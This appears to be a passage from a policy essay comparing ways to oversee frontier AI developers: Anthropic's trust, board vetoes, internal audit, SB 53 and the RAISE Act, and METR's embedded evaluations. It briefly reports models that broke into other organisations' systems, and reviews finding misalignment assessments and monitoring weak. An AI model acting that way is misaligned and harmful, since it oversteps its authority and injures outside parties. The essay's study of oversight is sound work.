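This is a fair warning that legal power is not enough, but it rests on two cases. The OpenAI case is also a doubtful example of overreach on safety, since WilmerHale's review found that the directors had acted because they no longer trusted Altman. The kill switch most threatens the trust when the public most needs its protection. If the trust's directors blocked a release that was profitable but too dangerous for the public, shareholders would have a financial reason to remove them.

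The critics mostly fear that the trustees will do too little. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", but also considers it one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance. Thezvi expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Experts consulted for the Associated Press article *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom* (Ortutay, 2026) add that Anthropic has wide freedom to choose how to measure its benefit to society.

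The day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, made a harsher attack in a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The economist Oliver Hart and the physicist Sheldon Glashow, both Nobel laureates, signed it, as did Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival developer xAI. The statement concerns Anthropic's conduct more than its structure, but one of its complaints is that the company dropped its commitment to pause. If the trustees objected to that change, they did not prevent it.

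Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the trust or its directors stopped a release. They may have had no good reason to stop one, or they may have settled disagreements in private. But the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, despite the committee's weaknesses, testified under oath to two formal delays.

Sharma suggests asking whether a company could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic almost certainly could, since it had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it sold shares to the public. But it has also committed to spend roughly $450 billion over the next seven to ten years on cloud contracts, most of which it cannot cancel. A long series of delays might leave it without enough revenue to pay for those contracts.

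### Founders at SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet

Anthropic's founders have less power than those of several competitors. Elon Musk was due to hold about 82% of the votes at xAI's owner, SpaceX, after SpaceX's listing. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares with ten votes each, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have long held a narrow majority of the votes together at Google's parent company, Alphabet. All three companies have independent directors, but the founders have enough votes to elect them, and none is known to have a board committee with explicit power to stop an AI release. At Anthropic, four founders must agree before they can carry a general vote, and people other than the founders choose most of the board.

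Meta's history also suggests that shareholders sometimes do more than founders to press for public protection. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, The Straits Times reports. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise such issues at its annual meetings, but Meta resisted. Anthropic's founders could defeat a similar proposal with their 50.1%, and the trust would have no vote on it.

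Founders who try to strengthen their control after a company has listed may be sued. On 21 October 2026 Meta announced that it would give shareholders new non-voting stock, which would help preserve Zuckerberg's control. A shareholder sued in the Delaware Court of Chancery six days later. Cloudflare, a web security and services company, had already proposed the same kind of plan, and its founders are also defending a lawsuit in that court. Legal 500 expects Meta's case to end differently because Zuckerberg's voting power is already in the company's charter, whereas Cloudflare's founders tried to add theirs seven years after listing. Anthropic's founders obtained their votes before the company sold any shares to the public, so investors could take the founders' control into account in the price they paid. That would make a similar lawsuit against Anthropic harder to win.

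## Proposals for independent safety oversight compared

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust depend on agreements specific to each company. Other proposals could apply to any developer. Some resemble a requirement for independent directors, and others resemble a rule on particular transactions, but triggered by a decision such as a release. A third group relies on outsiders, from invited researchers to government inspectors.

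### An auditor who reports to the board

A board safety committee with a veto still learns about safety tests mostly from managers, as ordinary independent directors do. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes giving boards a source of information that the chief executive does not control.

Schuett uses "internal audit" to mean a permanent team that tests whether the company's risk controls work and reports to the board, usually through the audit committee. This is narrower than the everyday meaning, which covers any check a company makes on itself. Most listed companies divide the work in a similar way. The people who build and sell the product manage its risks, risk and compliance specialists advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups. For example, if the chief risk officer told the board that a model was unlikely to help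 anyone make a biological weapon, the head of internal audit would tell the board whether the tests behind that statement were sound.

At an AI developer, the auditors would look for dangerous abilities that nobody had tested for, and for researchers who had played down a worrying result because they wanted to finish the model. They would also attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check whether the company was following its own safety framework. Schuett argues that the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate because a pause would be so expensive. An engineer who feared dismissal could go to the auditors, who could take the concern to the board without making dangerous technical details public.

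Schuett found no sign that any leading AI developer had an internal audit team. Such a team would annoy senior researchers and could delay a release by weeks or months. Managers also tend to influence auditors informally, and few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the practical details. It distinguishes audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (such as monitoring and access controls) and of the company's governance. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce experts and go out of date quickly. Audits of the surrounding systems stay valid for longer and rely more on ordinary security skills. Before the Hugging Face attack, an auditor who asked for the monitoring records of each test might have noticed that OpenAI's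 monitoring was not running.

Annual audits can also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits. They favour auditing different risks at different intervals, and see advantages in an in-house chief auditor who brings in outside specialists. The specialists would be more independent than the chief auditor, but every extra person who sees the company's secrets might leak them.

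Internal auditors cannot stop a release, so their usefulness depends on the board they report to. If the directors want the release as much as the chief executive does, a critical audit may change nothing.

### What current law requires

Developers' own policies already contain parts of a decision-level rule. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets points at which executives, the board and the trust can veto a big advance in capabilities, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. But Anthropic can rewrite the policy at any time, so the policy binds the company only as long as the company wants it to.

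California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, makes some of these promises enforceable. The largest developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, including their internal governance and their use of outside assessors. They must publish a report when they release a new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. They must also give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must normally pass those concerns to officers and directors every quarter.

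Of the five parts of a transaction-level rule, SB 53 has a trigger and a disclosure requirement but no approver. The developer largely writes its own standard, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. Neither law requires independent directors, a safety committee or an outside auditor.

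A developer that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. Not For Private Gain describes it as a weaker version of the company's Preparedness Framework. The older document covers models that OpenAI uses internally, and it commits the company to work with third parties and to stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities. The new one mostly covers models released to outsiders, omits the commitment to stop development, and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from third parties.

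Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a complaint from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework contains nothing binding on internal use. Amodei defends the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is valuable while the science is changing so fast, but it also allows a developer to lower its standard just before a difficult release.

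The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to Schuett's proposal. It is voluntary, but many leading developers have signed it. As Gomez and colleagues explain, signatories must make someone responsible for checking that their risk management works, and the board or an equivalent body must receive the results. The company can choose employees or outsiders to do the checking. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with exceptions, for example when the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It does not require the directors who receive the results to be independent of management.

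The dispute in Washington is partly about who should have the power to stop a model. In 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. It was a variation on a proposal called the Frontier Act. Thezvi thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Calvin objected that it seemed to set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Amodei replied that he had publicly argued since June for the government to have the power to block releases, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. The two positions are compatible, but the power would be of little use if officials could hardly ever meet the test for using it.

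A good law would also set the standard for safeguards before a developer needs it. In August 2026 OpenAI made a preliminary finding that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Its Preparedness Framework did not yet specify the safeguards such a model required, so the company had to devise them when it already had the model. OpenAI slowed its training while it worked on them, and Not For Private Gain credits it for that. But a company that has already paid for a model has the strongest reason to decide that the safeguards it can manage are good enough.

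### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside evaluator has no stake in a product launch, but its usefulness depends on what it can see and publish. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic are the best test so far. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment.

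The three METR researchers called their review "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. The researchers changed none of their conclusions while the company reviewed their work.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its training of the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This should worry a board more than the headline finding suggests, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable, which would remove the protection that their limits provide.

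Some of the evidence remained private. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can learn that these examples exist but cannot judge them. (The Anthropic *Risk Report* (2026) does include a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which is hardly a substitute for an outsider's.)

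An earlier METR review had found similar problems. Anthropic argued in its February report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used them. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. Directors who read only management's report would have reached the right answer for poor reasons, and relying on such reports could mislead them in other cases.

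METR then got much more access. It spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees to find out how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

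METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so more access did not mean that the public saw more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might help others build AI faster. He has a point, because publishing a faster way to build AI could itself increase the risk. A regulator or a board committee with its own experts could check such evidence in private.

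### Evaluators inside the company

Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Under this arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its permission to publish.

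OpenAI's terms were tighter in a pilot that summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, each sent one researcher for three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose which redactions OpenAI had made. In September Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, according to Korbak and colleagues.

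In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. He also thinks METR has too few people for the job and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

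The social ties are a concern, and they resemble those that troubled the judge in the Oracle case. METR takes donations rather than fees, but its research depends on free access to AI companies' models. Still, METR published two critical assessments in the month before Anthropic's stock market listing, when the company had strong reason to prefer silence.

A company can also discover problems while preparing for outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff assembling material for METR found a fourth incident in transcripts the search had missed. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Gyges is right that METR cannot make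 Anthropic do anything, but he underrates what a company may learn by preparing for a review.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the researchers' access to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The main gap is that Anthropic, unlike a bank, can choose its evaluators and send them away. UA.News also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations. Such an agreement may spread the practice, but evaluators still need a legal right to stay if the company turns hostile.

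A licensed verifier would be a compromise between an invited evaluator and a government inspector. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, proposed that the state authorise private bodies to certify AI systems. The government could then set minimum standards without hiring every expert itself. But if developers choose and pay their own verifiers, the verifiers may compete for customers by being lenient.

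### One release under two designs

The developer in the earlier example would gain $2 billion by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months. Its managers put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, low enough to make the release look worthwhile for society. The engineer who ran the tests thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000, far too high to justify the release.

Suppose first that a board committee has a veto. The chief executive approves the release and sends the committee a summary containing the lower estimate. If the directors hear nothing else, they will probably agree. But if an internal auditor tells them about the engineer, they can stop the release the same day without proving that the engineer is right. They might ask for one missing test and allow the release two weeks later. If they approve the model and it causes a disaster, they have probably broken no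 law, provided they informed themselves and acted in good faith.

Now suppose a law forbids the release unless the developer shows a panel that the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 5,000. The panel's members own no shares in AI companies. Thirty days before the release, the developer must give them the raw test results and any dissenting estimates from the staff who produced them. The managers' estimate meets the standard, but the engineer's does not. Because the developer has to prove its case, the panel must refuse until further tests settle the disagreement.

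| | Board committee with a veto | Decision-level rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the risk | Directors, mainly through managers unless they have their own staff | The panel, through evidence the law makes the developer hand over |
| Who decides | Directors, using their judgement | People without shares, applying a fixed limit |
| How fast | Within days, at any stage of development | Thirty days or more, but only for the decisions the law names |
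| If they wrongly approve | Directors may lose their reputations or seats | The panel can suspend the model, if that still helps |
| If they wrongly refuse | The company loses revenue and may replace the directors | The company loses revenue and can appeal or run more tests |

The rule would deal better with the suppressed estimate, but only if the engineer wrote the estimate down and the company obeyed the law. It is also slower, because thirty days is more than a quarter of a 110-day release cycle. Harmless models would have to wait too, although much of the review could overlap with the developer's own testing.

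The limit of 1 in 5,000 also looks more exact than it is, because nobody can measure the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened. Officials would probably replace the number with a list of tests and safeguards, and developers would learn to meet the items on it. A committee can demand a new test if a result looks suspiciously good, whereas a panel may have to approve a model that meets every written condition.

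Penalties matter more under the rule because it relies on the developer to submit its own decisions to the panel. A public release is easy to notice, so a fine slightly above $2 billion would cancel the $2 billion gain from skipping the panel. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.05% of that gain. Internal use is much easier to hide. If officials caught one violation in four, the fine for a decision worth $2 billion would have to exceed $8 billion. The difficulty of detecting internal use is a good reason to put auditors or evaluators inside the company, even if the law also requires approval from a panel.

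### Who pays the overseers and who can remove them

None of these designs is free from pressure, but the pressure comes from different people.

| Design | Expertise and access | Who pays | Who can end the role | Likely route to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent directors or safety committee | Board papers, but little time or technical help | The company | Whoever controls the seats | Shareholdings and managers' briefings |
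| Internal auditors | Wide access, but few people have the skills | The company | The board, if it keeps that power from managers | Careers inside the company |
| Panel for named decisions | Whatever the law makes developers disclose | Government or a levy on developers | The officials who appoint it | Hopes of a job in the industry |
| Embedded evaluators such as METR | Strong skills and near-employee access | Donors, with free use of models from developers | The developer, by withdrawing access | Friendships and the need to keep access |
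| Licensed verifiers | Whatever the licence guarantees | Usually the developer | The developer, by switching, or the state | Competition for customers |
| Regulator | Legal power to demand evidence, but perhaps too few experts | Taxpayers or a levy | The government | Political pressure and industry jobs |

Some of these weaknesses have fairly cheap remedies. A safety committee could choose the head of internal audit and the outside evaluators, receive their reports before managers do, and have the sole power to dismiss them. A levy on all developers could pay for evaluators, so that no company could punish a critical evaluator by cutting its fee. Evaluators also depend less on any one developer if they work with several. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so METR would not lose all its work if one of them withdrew.

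It is harder to protect evaluators from removal by voluntary agreement, because a company can usually end an agreement or let it expire. A law could require a developer to give a regulator 60 days' notice and written reasons before ending an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator keep working during that period. This would prevent a developer from quietly removing a critical evaluator in the week before a release, without requiring the government to choose the evaluators or run the tests.
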